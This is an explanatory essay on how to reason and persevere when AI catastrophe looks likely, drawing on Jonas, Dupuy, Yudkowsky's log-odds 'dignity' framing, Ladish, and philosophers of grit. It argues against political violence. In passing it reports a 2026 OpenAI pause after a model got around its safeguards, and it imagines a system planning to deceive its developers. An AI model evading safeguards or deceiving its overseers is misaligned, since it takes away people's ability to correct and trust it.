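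Sunstein's objection still applies to Jonas's rule when both prognoses are bad. If people fear extinction from AI and also extinction from a disease that AI could have stopped, they can't give priority to both fears. They have to go back to weighing probabilities, asking which disaster is more likely, and also ask which they could still correct. The rule works best when one option threatens humanity and the other only gives up a benefit.

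### Dupuy's fixed catastrophe

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy thinks that Jonas was right to take fear seriously, but that precautionary principles are based on a wrong diagnosis of the problem. In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* ("For an Enlightened Catastrophism", 2002), he argues that people often know enough about a coming disaster but fail to act because they don't believe what they know. He borrows an example from Henri Bergson, who recalled that a great war had seemed both probable and impossible before 1914, but quite natural once it began.

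More research would not remove this kind of disbelief. People who imagine many possible futures can easily assume that they will end up in a good one, so Dupuy proposes that they think of the catastrophe as a fixed part of their future and act as they would if they had foreseen it.

An obvious objection is that this is inconsistent. If the catastrophe is fixed, nobody can prevent it, and if people do prevent it, it was never going to happen. Dupuy answers that the forecast must stay true after people have reacted to it. In his view, people should picture a future bad enough to repel them and believable enough to make them act, so that the catastrophe will not happen, barring an accident. The accident must remain possible, because without it the catastrophe would no longer be part of the future people foresee. He thinks nuclear deterrence works in the same way, because a war could always start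 by mistake and people would have nothing to fear if deterrence were perfect.

Suppose a catastrophe has a 60% chance of happening if nobody expects it, and people reduce that chance by 11 percentage points for each point of risk they expect. If they believe a forecast of 0%, they do nothing and the chance stays at 60%. If they believe a forecast of 100%, they prevent the catastrophe. Both forecasts are wrong. The only forecast that is still correct after people respond to it is 5%, since 60 − (11 × 5) = 5.

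So Dupuy can avoid the inconsistency only by giving up the certainty that made his proposal distinctive. He denies that the remaining possibility of an accident is an ordinary probability. But a disaster that only an accident could cause looks much like an unlikely disaster to someone deciding what to do, and people find small chances easy to disbelieve. If they instead pretend to be certain that the disaster will happen, their belief may move them to act, but it will be false, and they will be poor judges of how much effort is enough.

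Sunstein's objection applies here too. A person could picture extinction by AI as the fixed future and campaign to stop AI development, or picture a plague that AI would have prevented and campaign to speed that development up. Dupuy's method could make either disaster feel real, but it provides no basis for choosing which one to picture.

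## How should one plan when success looks very unlikely?

Someone who has decided to act now but expects to fail still has to choose between plans. If every plan leaves the chance of success near zero, they may be tempted to stop comparing plans or to pretend that one will work. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post of 1 April 2022 proposed a way to avoid both mistakes.

### "Death with Dignity"

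The post announced a new strategy for MIRI. It claimed that humanity would not solve AI alignment, or even try very hard, so people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the announcement as ostensibly an April Fool's Day joke.

Yudkowsky had serious reasons for pessimism. MIRI had not solved alignment, and he thought nobody else's research would be ready in time. At best, he thought, people who study the inner workings of AI models might warn a company that its system could be planning to deceive it. The managers would not know how to respond, and would carry on because the warning might be wrong and their rivals were close behind. If the leading companies did stop, another would build the dangerous system a year or so later. OpenAI's pause in 2026, after one of its models got around its safeguards,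 went further than he expected managers to go, though it didn't stop the race.

The post defines dignity as humanity's log odds of survival, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of survival to the chance of extinction. A project that doubles the odds adds one bit of dignity, however low the odds were. Despite the name, dignity does not mean accepting death, since, as Yudkowsky pointed out, giving up the fight would not increase anyone's log odds.

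Many readers could not tell how much of the post Yudkowsky meant. A colleague at MIRI answered them in a comment that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, both endorsed. The colleague explained that only the title and a final answer, which half pretends the whole post is a prank, were jokes. The rest was Yudkowsky's honest view and a way of thinking that he had found motivating. The "0%" chance of survival was a loose way of saying the chance was very small. The colleague added that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and that its staff did not have to share Yudkowsky's outlook. Of the five MIRI researchers who had answered a survey about a year earlier, three put the risk of AI going badly wrong at 70% or less, and the other two put it at 96% and 98%.

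### The logistic curve

A 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1, and a 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99. Doubling the odds raises a chance *p* to 2*p*/(1 + *p*), so a 50% chance rises to about 67%, while a 1% chance rises only to about 2%.

| Chance of success before | Chance after doubling the odds | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
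| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |

Plotted against its log odds, the chance of success, *p*, follows an S-shaped logistic curve that is nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. With natural logarithms, the curve's slope is *p*(1 − *p*), so a small gain in log odds raises the probability by about *p*(1 − *p*) times that gain. The slope is 0.25 at a 50% chance of success and about 0.01 at a 1% chance. Yudkowsky thought humanity was far to the left on the curve, where it is so flat that even excellent work makes no visible difference to the probability.

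Even when success is very unlikely, projects that each add little alone can matter a great deal in combination. Suppose humanity has a 0.1% chance of survival and ten projects each double the odds. The first raises the chance by 0.1 percentage points, and the tenth raises it by about 17 points, to just over 50%. The tenth would also have added only 0.1 points if it had come first. A funder who assessed each project alone, at the starting odds, would expect all ten to add a total of one percentage point instead of about 50.

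Using log odds therefore corrects an error in judging work by its marginal effect. But the example assumes that ten such projects exist and that nothing else gets worse. Yudkowsky agreed that enough bits of dignity would save everyone, but told readers not to count on it. He expected a handful of projects to add a few bits and bad news to remove others.

### Where log odds and expected value disagree

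If people know how likely each plan is to succeed, log odds and expected value rank the plans in the same order, because a plan with better odds also has a higher probability of success. The rankings can differ when people are unsure how bad the situation is.

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an essay prompted partly by the "Death with Dignity" post, argues that confident and dramatic beliefs about technology have guided Yudkowsky's work throughout his career. According to the essay, the older beliefs proved wrong and the unresolved ones look overconfident in hindsight. A poor record doesn't show that he is wrong about AI, but it gives someone who finds his arguments convincing a reason to put some weight on a more hopeful view.

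Suppose someone is 90% confident that the chance of survival is 0.1% and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 50%. A project that doubles the odds in either case adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of survival if the grim view is right and 16.7 points if the hopeful view is right. Weighted by the person's confidence in each view, the gains are 0.09 and 1.67 points. About 95% of the expected benefit comes from the view the person thinks is probably false.

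Now suppose the person has to choose between a project that works only if the hopeful view is right and one that works only if the grim view is right.

| Project | Average gain in log odds | Gain in the chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles the odds only if the hopeful view is right | 0.1 bits | 1.67 percentage points |
| Doubles the odds only if the grim view is right | 0.9 bits | 0.09 percentage points |

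The first project adds almost 19 times as much expected value as the second, but the second adds nine times as much to the average log odds. To match the first in expected value, the second project would have to multiply the grim odds by about 20 instead of doubling them. Someone who wants humanity to survive should choose the first, since raising the log odds is valuable only because it makes survival more likely.

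One reader of the post pointed out a stranger result, that a person who wanted the highest average log odds would sometimes refuse free information. Suppose a test would reveal whether the chance of survival is 0.1% or 1%, and the two are equally likely. Before the test, the chance is 0.55%. After it, the average of the two possible log odds corresponds to a chance of only about 0.32%. The test would therefore count as a loss, even though learning the answer leaves humanity no worse off and might help people choose a better plan. In Arrow and Fisher's model of the value of waiting, by contrast, free information never makes the expected result worse.

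Yudkowsky replied that log odds are a short-run goal. He compared pursuing them to sensible gambling, in which a gambler stakes only part of their money on each bet and refuses to stake all of it on a 51% chance of doubling it. Staking everything has a positive expected return, but a gambler who did so ten times in a row would have only about a 0.1% chance of avoiding bankruptcy. In the long run, he said, people should aim for the probability of survival itself.

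The reader answered that anyone who expects to keep gaining log odds should already be more hopeful, because a forecast should include foreseeable progress. That is true of forecasts, but the work can still improve the odds compared with nobody doing it, even if ten good projects only offset ten pieces of bad news.

Yudkowsky's own habits also suggest that he does not value every bit equally. He wrote that he had worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, because effort matters more where the curve is steep. By 2022 he was trying a little less hard. The 2025 essay *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* similarly advises people to work more and play less in the middle of the curve, and to sacrifice less of the present at the bottom. It describes this as a trade between the selves a person might be in different worlds, in which the self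 whose efforts matter more works harder and the other gets more time for hobbies.

The essay's writer guesses that the chance of a good outcome despite reckless development might be 3% or 5%. A small gain in log odds raises the probability almost nine times as much at 50% as at 3%. If every bit of log odds had the same value, there would be no reason to reduce effort at 3%. Log odds are best understood here as a way to measure progress too small to see in percentages, with survival still the goal.

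### Convenient assumptions

People can easily abuse the advice to work for the hopeful case. Someone with a clever scheme may admit that it probably can't work, then argue that everyone will die if it doesn't, so they might as well assume that it will. Yudkowsky rejected this argument as a way of escaping unpleasant thoughts.

His most basic objection was that humanity is unlikely to survive that way. If it does survive, he thought, it will be because people faced how bad things were and were ready when something unexpectedly went right. He added that people rarely make only one such assumption. A researcher might first assume that alignment is easier than it looks. When their plan turns out to need ten more years, they assume that AI will be slow to arrive. When it turns out to need every company to adopt it, they assume that every company will. If each assumption has an independent 10%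 chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 1 in 1,000. The researcher may feel that they are still working on a 10% chance because they considered the assumptions one at a time.

The extra assumptions can reverse the earlier calculation. If a project would raise the chance of survival from 50% to 66.7%, but only if an assumption with a 10% chance of being true holds, it adds 1.67 percentage points in expectation. With three such assumptions, it adds less than 0.02 points. The dull project, which doubles the odds in the grim case, adds about 0.1 points, making it about six times as good. Yudkowsky said that if an argument of this kind justified betting everything on something improbable, a person could use it only once.

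He also thought that people overrate their schemes even before they add any assumptions. In a field as unforgiving as AI alignment, he wrote, an idea that seems certain to work might have a 50% chance, and one that seems to have a 40% chance has none. These figures are a rule of thumb, not based on a record of past attempts, and taken literally they would rule out almost every new idea. But the optimizer's curse is also a reason to discount such estimates, since a scheme chosen as the most promising of many probably looks better than it is.

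Yudkowsky recommended that people plan for the world they think they live in, while staying ready in case they are wrong about it in some helpful way. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* calls this "creating space for miracles". One example is a research team that can run large experiments and whose members can trust one another to keep results private. Such a team might achieve little today but could make use of an unexpected discovery.

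Preparing for many possible surprises can be worth more than betting on one. Suppose there are 20 ways in which things might unexpectedly improve, each with a 1% chance, and no two can happen together. A plan designed for one of them has a 1% chance of being useful. A team that could help in any of the 20, but only half as much, has a 20% chance of being useful, and so ten times the expected value. Preparing this way doesn't require believing that any particular surprise is coming.

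The essay applies the same standard to pessimism. Its writer reports being tempted to raise their estimate of the chance of doom, because certainty can be easier to live with than doubt and a person without hope has less to fear from bad news. Assuming that all is lost can therefore be convenient too, and it excuses people from looking for anything that might help.

### Playing to one's outs

In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish (2022) accepted Yudkowsky's pessimism for the sake of argument and agreed that people should try to increase the log odds of survival. But he objected to the name "death with dignity" and its mood. He proposed "playing to your outs" instead, a phrase from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, in which a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win the game.

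Suppose a card player will lose next turn unless they draw one of two particular cards from the 40 left in the deck. They have a 5% chance of drawing one, and should make whatever move lets them win if they do. The move may make the other 38 cards less useful, but that doesn't matter because the player would lose with those anyway. Good players do this while knowing that they will probably lose.

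Ladish recognized that this reasoning could be used to justify convenient assumptions. He distinguished assuming something improbable because it is comfortable from working on something that must go right for humanity to avoid extinction. Any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, so people may reasonably work on one of them even if they doubt the others will happen.

For example, suppose survival requires a method for aligning AI, enough time to use it, and companies willing to use it. If each has an independent 10% chance, the chance of all three is 1 in 1,000, the same as for the researcher with three convenient assumptions. But someone who raises the chance of finding a method from 10% to 20% doubles the chance of survival, whoever finds it and however the other two problems get solved. The researcher's plan helps only if all three assumptions are true, and working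 on it may lead them to neglect every future in which any assumption is false.

The test is whether most successful futures would need what a person is working on. People can fail this test without noticing. An inventor may sincerely believe that no future could succeed without their invention, and the belief becomes more tempting the longer they have been working.

Several readers thought the comparison with cards was misleading because a player knows what is in the deck. In life, people may think something is an out when it isn't, and they may miss most of the real ones. Suppose a planner sees one way to succeed, with a 2% chance, but misses others that add up to 5%. If pursuing the first ruins the others, the planner will believe they have raised the chance of success from zero to 2% when they have cut it from 5% to 2%.

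Another reader noted that one remaining way to succeed might be for the near future to go less badly than expected. If so, ordinary careful work is better than almost any desperate gamble. A third worried that a hundred people who each planned around their own unlikely way to succeed would get in one another's way.

Ladish replied that people without a path to victory will probably lose, and that in most futures where humanity survives, somebody will have found a path and followed it. He knew of no outs himself, but he was working on things an out might require and hoping others would find one. That is close to what Yudkowsky recommended, and Ladish had said from the start that he thought the two strategies were the same. The objection about unknown outs mainly applies to plans that would use up or destroy something other people might need. It is no reason to avoid research or recruitment,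 which leave other paths open.

*Every point of intervention* (tsvibt, 2025), a later essay, argues for trying many approaches at once and interrupting the path to disaster wherever possible. It opens with a passage from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel in which a character refuses to say whether he is confident in his plan, because nothing limits him to one plan. In the example above, each of the three requirements had one route with a 10% chance of working. If people opened three independent routes to each requirement, each route still with a 10% chance, the chance of meeting each requirement would rise to about 27%, and the chance of meeting all three would rise from 0.1% to about 2%.

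### The argument over motivation

Much of the dispute was about which way of thinking keeps people working. Someone who cares about survival but believes nothing they do will make it likely may do nothing at all. One reader listed three ways to avoid this. People can change how they react to bad odds, which is hard. They can persuade themselves the odds are better, but false beliefs affect other beliefs and lead to bad decisions. Or they can adopt a goal they can reach, as Yudkowsky suggested, and accept the smaller risk that pursuing it will sometimes lead them to act wrongly.

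Critics thought this risk was larger than it sounded. One asked readers to imagine a starving mother locked in a vault that they will probably fail to open. The critic argued that someone looking for a way to get her out will find better plans than someone looking for a dignified attempt. Yudkowsky had once made a similar point, warning that people who aim only to do their best with what they have can easily convince themselves that they have done it.

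People reported very different reactions. Ladish found the idea of dying with dignity depressing because it made him think of a terminally ill patient. He said a leading alignment researcher had lost motivation after hearing Yudkowsky say repeatedly that every plan would fail. One reader said the post had made them cry. Another said it had helped convince them that nobody knew what to do, so they had decided to work on alignment. A third compared it to soldiers in a hopeless battle who stop expecting a miracle and resolve to fight until they die.

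These are honest accounts of how individuals felt, but they don't show which approach works better. The commenters chose to write, nobody checked how much work they did afterwards, and anyone who gave up entirely had little reason to comment. Experiments on despair are better evidence. Ladish was very confident that Yudkowsky's framing was bad for himself, somewhat confident that his own would help people like him, and not very confident that it would suit people in general. Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI advised readers to try different attitudes and keep whichever worked for them.

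Yudkowsky's December 2025 post *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* treats staying sane as a skill and advises people not to make the end of the world about themselves, according to a summary by the podcast Askwho Casts AI.

### Why bad odds don't justify desperate acts

Even when disaster is almost certain, "there is nothing to lose" is a bad reason to try something extreme. If there is any chance of success, that chance can still be lost. If the chance is zero whatever anyone does, an extreme act can't help, so nothing justifies the harm it does.

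Suppose humanity has a 2% chance of survival. An extreme act has a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising this to 50%, and a 1 in 5 chance of provoking a reaction that cuts it to 1%. The first possibility adds about 0.05 percentage points in expectation, and the second subtracts 0.2. The act makes survival less likely, even before counting the people it hurts. The size of the future doesn't change this result, because it multiplies the harm from a backlash as much as the benefit from success. People who cite the stakes to defend an extreme act usually apply them only to the benefit.

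On 10 April 2026 an attacker threw an incendiary device at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old man. *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* (Duffy, 2026) reports that he had spent time in online forums about the risks of AI, including a public chat server run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause the development of advanced AI. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and all other violence, and said the man had posted 34 messages in about two years.

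PauseAI told Duffy that the suspect was not a formal member and that the attack was the opposite of everything it stood for. According to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), the group already vetted its volunteers and tightly controlled its messages to avoid any link with extreme views. It still had to spend the following days answering questions about the alleged crime.

Three days after the attack, Yudkowsky published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which argues that violence doesn't become effective because people are desperate. A parent can't cure a child's cancer by killing puppies, no matter how certain the diagnosis or how great the sacrifice. Attacks on AI developers wouldn't work either, because if one researcher, executive or company disappeared, others would take over the work and buy the same chips. Only a rule that applied everywhere could stop superintelligence, and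 individual violence can't create such a rule.

The essay adds that movements committed to non-violence achieve their aims more often, because violent ones lose the sympathy of the public and politicians. One commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* questioned this evidence, arguing that researchers are reluctant to publish findings that violence works, and that successful violent groups frighten people out of calling them violent. Another asked in reply whether Hamas's violence had brought Palestinian independence any closer. Publication bias may well make the evidence look stronger than it is. But the case against attacking AI developers doesn't depend on that evidence, because other developers would replace the victims even if violence had worked for another movement.

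A different reader asked what people should do if governments refuse to act. Someone answered that an armed group would have to defeat the American and Chinese states, which would be much harder than winning a vote.

Yudkowsky does accept one kind of force. He wants a treaty to put specialised AI chips under international supervision, and if diplomacy failed, he would have states destroy a data centre that violated it. He distinguishes this from private violence because people can learn what a law forbids and avoid the penalty by obeying it. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary may still find the proposal alarming. But they can argue against it in public before anybody enforces it, whereas victims of a private attack get no chance to object beforehand.

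Desperate acts also damage the trust that other people's efforts depend on. In Grace's game with a 50% risk of destruction, two players hold back if each is 85% sure the other will, but race if each is only 70% sure. An attack or a threat could easily reduce confidence by that much. It would also hurt groups such as MIRI, which needs officials to listen to it because by 2024 it expected to put policy and communications ahead of research, according to its update on the EA Forum.

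Lying can do similar damage. In the 2022 post, Yudkowsky considered whether people should exaggerate the chance of success to raise money or keep the public calm. He answered that if good people lied, nobody could learn anything from what they said, and they could no longer coordinate when a real opportunity appeared. He also advised against panicking in public, because it would lead others to associate belief in the danger with people who can't control themselves.

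All of these are arguments about consequences, and a person who calculated the consequences badly could reach the opposite conclusion. Yudkowsky, who defends expected utility reasoning, thought this was a common failing. Asked whether to rob a bank and give the money to the poor, some people count the help to the poor as a consequence but forget the loss of trust and what would happen if others did the same. He told such people to stop reasoning by expected utility and rely on their ordinary sense of good and bad behaviour.

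Others don't want the question to depend on a calculation. After the attack, the blogger thezvi wrote in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that violence is ineffective and hurts the cause, but would be immoral even if it worked. A rule like this guards against mistakes as well as bad motives, because someone desperate enough to consider violence is in a poor position to estimate what it would achieve.

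Some critics blame the pessimists for the desperation. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter called AI Panic, told Fortune that nobody should be surprised when constant warnings of imminent extinction drive someone to extremes. Yudkowsky had answered this objection in 2022, saying that he had spent years trying not to alarm people, that it had not helped, and that humanity was more likely to survive if people could discuss the danger openly.

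We can't tell from one attack how much the warnings contributed to it. Doug McAdam, a sociologist who studies political movements, told Duffy that it is not unusual for a movement like this to produce a radical flank. thezvi thought the most frightening reaction came from ordinary Instagram users, who cheered the attack for reasons that had nothing to do with extinction. People's reactions don't affect whether the warnings are true. But anyone who gives them can predict that a few listeners will be desperate, and can explain in the same speech or article why violence would make things worse.

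## Is it rational to persevere when the evidence says one will probably fail?

Ambitious plans usually go badly for a long time before they succeed, if they ever do. Someone who happily accepted a 10% chance of success in January may find it hard to keep working in June, after the first experiments have failed. In his 2018 post "On Doing the Improbable", Yudkowsky complained that most people can't keep working after such setbacks.

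Yudkowsky guessed that people need to feel about 70% sure of success before they will carry on through a bad period, unless they are personally driven. He thought most people would have given up on writing his Harry Potter novel or doing his alignment research after a few months of serious difficulty, unless they had started out thinking success was about ten times likelier than he did. But good reasoning rarely supports odds as high as 70% for an ambitious project. An organiser who wants people to persist therefore seems to need either false forecasts or extraordinary charisma, and Yudkowsky asked whether anyone had found another way.

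The 70% is an informal estimate, based on Yudkowsky's impression of other people. One reader replied that his chance of success at such projects was probably far higher than most people's, so those who would have quit might have been right to do so. But if the figure is even roughly correct, ordinary bad luck will end most projects. Suppose a project starts with an 80% chance of success, then suffers a setback that is twice as likely if the project is going to fail as if it is going to succeed. The setback cuts the odds of success from 4:1 to 2:1, or 67%, which is below the 70% threshold, so everyone quits.

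Readers suggested several remedies. One had interviewed product managers at technology companies around San Francisco, who agreed that nobody can run a project there without appearing almost certain of success. They therefore chose intermediate goals that were almost certainly achievable, useful in their own right, and a step towards the harder goal. If a goal takes four stages and each has an 80% chance of success, the chance of completing all four is only 41%, yet each stage passes the 70% test. A team loses little by thinking about one stage at a time if each is useful in itself. Otherwise, the manager has merely hidden the overall odds, much as a researcher can by making three convenient assumptions in a row.

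Other readers had stuck with unlikely projects because they expected to gain something even if they failed, such as experience, enjoyment or respect for having tried. One had persuaded people to attempt difficult things by making failure hurt less. Someone who sees a failure as proof of arrogance, rather than as one bad bet, probably won't try again. Yudkowsky added that good pay helps.

Another reader worried about honesty, having hesitated to tell people that their projects would probably fail, even when the projects were worth attempting. If many people hold back like this, a group that relies on confidence will know less and less about its real chances.

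The sharpest objection came from a critic who argued that people who stop may be right to. Someone who isn't driven, isn't paid and doesn't expect to succeed has little obvious reason to continue. Others answered that a large enough prize can justify working on something with a 30% chance of success. The critic then imagined a man who never believed the project mattered, agreed to help because he couldn't explain his doubts, and later blamed poor motivation for doing nothing. His friend tried to fix his motivation when she should have asked what he really thought. Even a sincere believer may be unable to tell a hard problem from an impossible one, since both can involve years of work without a solution.

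### Requiring more evidence before giving up

Morton and Paul (2019), in *Grit*, argue that people often abandon a goal because they lose confidence, not because their willpower runs out. A graduate student whose papers journals keep rejecting may want an academic career as much as ever but stop believing that more effort will get her one. Morton and Paul cite an experiment on spatial reasoning tests, on which men usually do better than women. The gap vanished when the experimenters made everyone answer every question, which suggests that less confident people had been giving up on questions they could have answered.

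Losing confidence after setbacks is often reasonable, because setbacks are evidence that a project may fail. A person who chooses by expected value should also switch projects as soon as another option looks better. But almost every long project looks worse than some alternative at some point, so a person who always switched would be unlikely to finish one.

Morton and Paul base their answer on what they call an evidential threshold, the amount of evidence a person requires before changing a belief. People already adjust this threshold to their situation. Someone who must reach the bank today will want better evidence that it is open than someone who could easily go tomorrow. Morton and Paul think committing to a goal should likewise raise a person's threshold for revising her expectation of success above an impartial observer's. One disastrous essay may be enough to rule out English for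 a student who has not yet chosen a subject, but one bad exam should not be enough to make her leave physics once she has committed to it.

She may do this only where the evidence allows more than one reasonable conclusion. She doesn't conclude that she will succeed just because believing it would be useful. She keeps count of setbacks and changes her methods in response, and if they continue, her confidence should eventually fall sharply. Her higher threshold also applies to good news, so one encouraging result won't make her complacent.

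A researcher is trying to make a vaccine against a whole family of viruses. She and a colleague initially give her approach a 30% chance of being sound, and they agree that she should move to other work if this falls below 10%. An unsound approach fails every trial, but nobody knows how often a sound one fails. The colleague guesses half the time and she guesses four times in five, and both guesses fit what is known.

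| Failed trials in a row | Colleague's estimate that the approach is sound | Researcher's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 18% | 26% |
| 2 | 9.7% | 22% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 15% |
| 6 | 0.7% | 10.1% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 8.2% |

The colleague would stop after two failures, while the researcher can reasonably continue until the seventh. If she then decides that sound approaches must fail 19 times in 20, which would let her continue through 26 failures, she is deluding herself. Continuing after even a single trial would also be delusional if that trial showed that these viruses will always mutate to escape the vaccine.

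Some philosophers, who think that a body of evidence supports only one conclusion, will say that the researcher has no right to pick the guess that suits her. If the two guesses are equally credible, she should give them equal weight, and she would then stop after the fourth failure. Morton and Paul have to hold that there is often no single correct way to weigh such guesses. This is plausible when a field is new and has no record of past attempts, but much less plausible when hundreds of similar projects have already ended.

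A commitment also can't change the meaning of evidence that a person already has. An adult who has repeatedly tried and failed to run a mile in under ten minutes can't justify optimism about becoming a world-class runner by resolving to become one. For the same reason, the threshold account offers little help with Yudkowsky's problem. It can justify lowering a 30% estimate more slowly, but not raising it to the 70% that he thinks people need.

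### People who can't afford to fail

Morton and Paul doubt that everyone should reason in this way. Poor people often live in less predictable conditions, so their first estimates of success may be less reliable. A setback that would barely affect others can also ruin them. For example, a student who stays in a course and fails may lose his funding and have to leave college.

Morton and Paul quote a story that the psychologist Claude Steele heard from a colleague about organic chemistry at Princeton, a course that can decide who gets into medical school. Advisers told struggling students to drop it and take it again later or elsewhere. Most white and Asian students did. Black students more often stayed, and many got low grades that endangered their plans. Other research has linked determined effort under poverty and discrimination to high blood pressure and heart disease. Morton and Paul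 conclude that the same persistence may be rational for a privileged person and irrational for someone with few resources, though they ask for more evidence. They call this result distressing and blame the unjust circumstances.

Radoilska (2023), in *Is Grit Irrational for Akratic Agents?*, discusses people with addictions, whose past failures give them strong evidence that they will fail again. She thinks they already pay too much attention to this evidence and need more resilience than other people, and that telling them to stay alert to signs of failure would make their situation worse.

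The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the people in their examples have different alternatives. The chemistry student who drops the course can take it again next year, but someone who stops trying to recover from an addiction has no comparable option. Whether it makes sense to persevere depends on what a person would have left if they stopped, as well as how much they could lose by continuing.

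### Deciding and predicting

Marušić (2022), in *No Grit without Freedom*, compares a graduate student who keeps sending papers to a leading journal with a gambler who keeps playing a slot machine. Their odds may be similar and both may sacrifice a lot, but only the student seems rational. According to Marušić, this is because her efforts help determine the result, whereas the gambler has no influence once the coin is in the slot. He thinks Morton and Paul miss this because they base resilience on having made a commitment, which a gambler can make too.

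He finds two further problems in their account. Since a commitment can't change how a person reads evidence she has already considered, people who thought least before starting have the most room to be resilient afterwards. The committed person also can't satisfy a bookmaker who asks why she will succeed where so many have failed. Her true answer is that a high threshold suits someone in her position, which gives the bookmaker no reason to expect her to succeed.

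In Marušić's view, whether a person will keep working is for her to decide, so she should not treat it as something to predict. She takes setbacks as information about how hard the task is and looks for another way to do it.

A researcher's resolve can justify a difference between her estimate of success and an observer's. Suppose a vaccine has a 25% chance of working for anyone who spends ten years on it, and 40% of researchers stay with such projects that long. An observer who knows nothing else about this researcher will give her a 10% chance. If she has firmly decided to stay, she can say 25% without using any special standard of evidence. She can't go higher than 25%, because her resolve doesn't affect whether the approach is sound. If she has quit three similar projects, she also has reason to doubt her resolve. Morton and Paul had answered an earlier version of Marušić's view by pointing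 out that people with hard goals seldom know whether trying will be enough. Marušić agrees that how much an outcome is up to someone is partly a question of fact.

### Hope without confidence

Perhaps people can persevere without any confidence of success. Rioux (2022), in *Hope as a Source of Grit*, describes two aspiring novelists, Gabriel and Jules, who have each received rejections from six publishers. They want success equally and agree that it is unlikely, but Jules looks for other work while Gabriel keeps revising his manuscript. Rioux says that Gabriel has hope, meaning that he focuses on how good success would be rather than on how improbable it is. As a result, he prefers an option that might go very well to one that will probably go fairly well.

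To show that both men can be rational, Rioux uses Buchak's theory of risk, which lets bold people give unlikely good outcomes extra weight, just as it lets cautious people give them less. In her example, a writer who persists has a 1/2 chance of ending up very poor, a 1/4 chance of ending up merely poor, and a 1/4 chance of becoming a novelist. If *u* is the value of an outcome and *r* is the weight the writer gives to a probability, persisting is worth

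*u*(very poor) + *r*(1/2) × [*u*(poor) − *u*(very poor)] + *r*(1/4) × [*u*(novelist) − *u*(poor)]

Suppose the three outcomes are worth 0, 20 and 200, and an ordinary job is worth 60. If Jules takes the probabilities as they are, persisting is worth 10 + 45 = 55, so he should take the job. If Gabriel replaces each probability with its square root, persisting is worth about 14 + 90 = 104, so he should keep writing. But if the chance of becoming a novelist were 1 in 10,000, and the chance of avoiding the worst outcome were still a half, persisting would be worth only about 16 to Gabriel, and even he should take the job.

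Morton and Paul rejected accounts of hope that require "two sets of books", one for what a person believes and another for what she acts on. They compared this to believing a ladder is unsafe but climbing it as if it were safe. Rioux avoids the problem because Gabriel has one set of beliefs and accepts more risk than Jules. Her account also suits Yudkowsky's projects better, since it doesn't require anyone to feel 70% sure.

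Someone who keeps focusing on the outcome they hope for may stop noticing bad news. Rioux replies that a person can think less about the odds and still respond when they change, though she admits that this is hard. She also calls hope unreasonable when it ruins a person's other goals, for example when the novel leaves no time for anything else.

### Belief that improves the odds

Confidence sometimes makes success more likely. The best-known example comes from the philosopher William James, quoted in *Self-Verifying Beliefs* (Lee, 1999). A climber in the Alps can escape only by a terrible leap of a kind he has never tried. He jumps well if he trusts himself, but if he doubts, he hesitates until he is exhausted, jumps in despair and falls. James concluded that the climber should believe he can do it.

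How confident a climber should be of clearing a gap depends on how much confidence improves his chances. Suppose a confident climber clears it 70% of the time and a frightened one 30% of the time. A confident climber who expects a 70% chance will be right, and so will a frightened one who expects 30%. Since both estimates are accurate, the climber has good reason to prefer the first. But he would still be wrong to feel certain, and if confidence raised his chance only from 5% to 10%, the example would not justify believing he had a 70% chance.

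Morton and Paul doubt that such cases explain much perseverance. Confidence may be most of what a public speaker needs, but years of hard work depend more on practice and sacrifice, and an overconfident person may not see the need for them. The vaccine researcher may run better trials if she is in good spirits, but her beliefs won't affect whether the virus mutates. James's argument is stronger where people must rely on one another, as with the volunteers who will join a campaign only if they expect others to.

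In *The Will to Believe* (1896), James defended a right to believe only "at our own risk" and on questions that the intellect can't settle. He was answering W. K. Clifford, who had condemned all belief on insufficient evidence. Clifford's example was a shipowner who talks himself into thinking that an old ship is sound and sends its passengers to their deaths. James's climber differs from the shipowner because he risks only himself and his belief helps him succeed, while the shipowner's belief can't make the ship safer.

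### When other people bear the cost

Someone working to prevent a catastrophe is in some ways more like the shipowner than the climber. Gabriel has mostly wasted his own time if he never publishes, but if a safety researcher clings to a method that doesn't work, other people may rely on it, and the money and skilled staff it used aren't available for anything better. Morton and Paul told poor students to stay alert to bad news because failure would do them too much harm, and the same reasoning seems to apply when failure would do too much harm to everyone.

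But giving up too early also harms other people, so high stakes alone don't favour quitting. Imagine 100 laboratories, each with a different vaccine approach that has a 30% chance of being sound, and assume the researcher was right that sound approaches fail four trials in five. If every laboratory stops after one success or two failures, they will run about 194 trials and about 11 will succeed, or 18 trials per success. If those without a success continue until their seventh failure, they will run about 415 more trials for 13 more successes, or 32 trials per success. A funder who can find new approaches of the same quality should therefore pay for those first. If there are none, the extra trials may be well worth the money. These figures leave out what researchers learn from each failure and the time they need to start something new, both of which favour persistence.

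Morton and Paul let a committed person use a higher threshold because she has to protect herself from despair. A funder is an outsider and doesn't have that need, so a foundation can back a stubborn researcher while judging her results by an impartial standard. For instance, the two can agree before the first trial how many failures will end the grant. This is harder in a small field where everyone knows everyone else. Marušić thinks that people persevere more easily in a community that shares their outlook, but such a community may have no impartial observers.

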